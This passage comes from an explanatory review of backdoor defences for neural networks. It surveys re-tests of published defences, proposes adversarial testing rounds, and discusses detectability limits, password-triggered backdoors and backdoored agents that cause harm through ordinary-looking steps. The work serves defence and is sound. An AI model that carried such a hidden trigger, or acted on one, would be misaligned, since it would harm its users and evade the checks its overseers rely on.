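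Some protection needs neither a scanner nor new research. Gao and colleagues suggest getting models from several unrelated suppliers and accepting an answer only if most of the models agree. Using three sign detectors would triple the running cost, but two clean ones would outvote a backdoored one. Like the voting scheme described earlier, this fails if all the models come from the same backdoored checkpoint.

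### How well have researchers tested their defences?

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Their figures suggest that defences are not scarce. Only seven of the conference papers date from 2018 to 2020, when Gao and colleagues described defence as far behind. By comparison, 135 date from 2023 to 2025, even though the count stops before NeurIPS 2025.

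There are many of these papers, but their tests are limited. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the far larger ImageNet-1K. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021. Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, and only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

About 58% of the papers Abad and colleagues counted consider an adaptive attacker, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against one. The share is higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). However, considering an adaptive attacker does not guarantee a rigorous test, because researchers who design both the defence and the attack on it have little incentive to make the attack strong.

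Nearly 60% of the defences act only after training. Abad and colleagues want more work on protecting the data and the training run, where a defender can stop a backdoor from forming. They acknowledge that people who download a finished model can't use such defences. Because so many users are in this position, the emphasis on finished models doesn't look like a mistake.

### What happened when defences were re-tested

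Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 16 defences against five attacks on four network architectures and three datasets. They used the default settings in each defence's published code.

Several defences did well on MNIST, but only Metasift, which checks the data before training, did well on ImageNet-1K. It cut the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% on all four architectures. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish.

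Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, however, which has small images in 100 classes. The table shows results for seven of the defences on that dataset, averaged over attacks and architectures:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoned data | Clean accuracy, 1% of data poisoned | Attack success rate, 1% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
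| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

AIBD almost eliminated the backdoors, but its models were barely more accurate than random guessing. The averages for PDB and NAD don't show how much their results varied by attack. Both cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less but worked poorly against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct.

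Abad and colleagues say that using default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. An owner whose model drops to 12% accuracy, as in the Metasift row, will notice on ordinary test images and can try other settings. The BadExpert row is more worrying in practice, because the backdoor still works 74% of the time and the owner sees nothing wrong.

The researchers also repeated one experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so a good result from a single run may be due to chance.

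Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences on varied datasets, architectures and attacks rather than on many similar ones. They want researchers to include both simple and adaptive attacks, because defences that cope with hard attacks sometimes fail on easy ones. For example, the original BadNets attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence. They also want researchers to report several runs, the running time and the effect on models with no backdoor, and to give rival defences equal tuning.

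The experiments took more than 170 days of computing, and the whole study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Few groups could repeat that for every new defence, so Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that everyone can compare against.

For image classifiers, better tests of existing defences now look more valuable than another new defence. New defences are easier to justify for language models and agents, because most of the 183 papers study images and the re-tests used only images. But if a new defence for agents were tested only on a few old attacks, its users would have no better idea of whether it protects them.

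Forethought proposes a way to test defences in which both sides keep working:

1. The defenders choose their best methods and stop changing them.
2. The attackers try to evade those methods. If they fail, they get more power, such as the ability to insert more data or to practise against the defence.
3. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders respond.
4. If the defenders can't recover, they get more help, such as extra computing power or a record of the training data.

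The 2022 challenge had one such exchange. This version would repeat it, making attack and defence papers parts of the same experiment. Repeating the exchange should produce better defences and show what a defender needs for them to work.

### What would count as progress?

Reese and colleagues end with a list of open problems. For most of these, they ask for "more effective" or "better" methods, so it isn't always clear what would count as a solution.

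**Theory of detectability.** They want to understand why some backdoors are harder to detect than others, partly by treating detection as a statistical hypothesis test. A useful result would be a limit that no scanner can beat. If *P* is the distribution of clean models and *Q* that of backdoored ones, a standard result says that for any scanner

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If it were 0.3, a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss at least 65% of backdoored models. This distance is hard to estimate for networks with millions of weights, and it changes with the attacker's method. The experts in *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers AI reliability and security in general, favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work. Without some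 theory, though, nobody can tell whether a poor scanner could be improved or has already reached the limit set by this distance.

Reese and colleagues want to know how common natural trojans are and how to tell them from planted triggers. A convincing test would compare natural and planted triggers of equal strength. Researchers could plant triggers that work on 60% of images, find clean models with natural trojans that also work on 60%, and see whether a scanner can tell them apart. If no scanner could, that would fit Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that the two are indistinguishable without further assumptions. Investigators would then have to rely on other evidence, such as training records.

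Gao and colleagues point out that people who download models or outsource training usually lack the computing power to train many reference models for comparison. These users would need a scanner that works without reference models, with a threshold its makers set in advance and error rates that hold for suppliers and architectures the makers have never seen. AI agents that audit weights may be the closest so far, but they have not yet shown a low enough false-alarm rate.

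In 2020, Gao and colleagues found only two defences with mathematical proofs, and both assumed that the trigger changes the input by a limited amount. A sticker can easily exceed such a limit. A stronger guarantee for backdoor removal would be a proof that, for a broad class of triggers, the cleaned model gives the same answer with and without the trigger on a stated share of inputs, while remaining accurate enough to use.

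Forethought suggests a less formal approach for backdoors that respond to a password. The defender plants several passwords, trains the model to let a "master password" override them all, and includes the master password in every prompt. The important test is whether the master password also overrides a password the defender didn't plant. Success would be encouraging but not a guarantee, because the next attacker might plant a password differently.

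TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents, or models for audio and speech. An agent can do harm through a series of individually ordinary steps, so checking for one fixed sentence isn't enough. A better test would give backdoored agents real tasks in an isolated system and record how often they cause harm and how often the defence blocks legitimate work. Forethought would count it as a win for the defender if other controls prevent the harm, even if the backdoor goes undetected.

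Recovered triggers often look like noise, which gives an operator little idea of what to fix. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, which recovers a rough trigger from an image classifier, uses a second model to describe it in words, and then has an image generator redraw it more clearly. In a 2024 competition, 100 people chose what each redrawn trigger showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

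People recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a fork 85% of the time. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern or wood grain, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing. Only 3% recognised the apple, which the method had described as a blue and green object in someone's hands. An image generator can produce a clear picture of the wrong thing, and an operator who trusted it would look for the wrong trigger. A fuller test would include clean models, to measure how often the method produces a convincing picture of a trigger that doesn't exist. It would also check whether people can use the picture to activate or repair a real backdoor.
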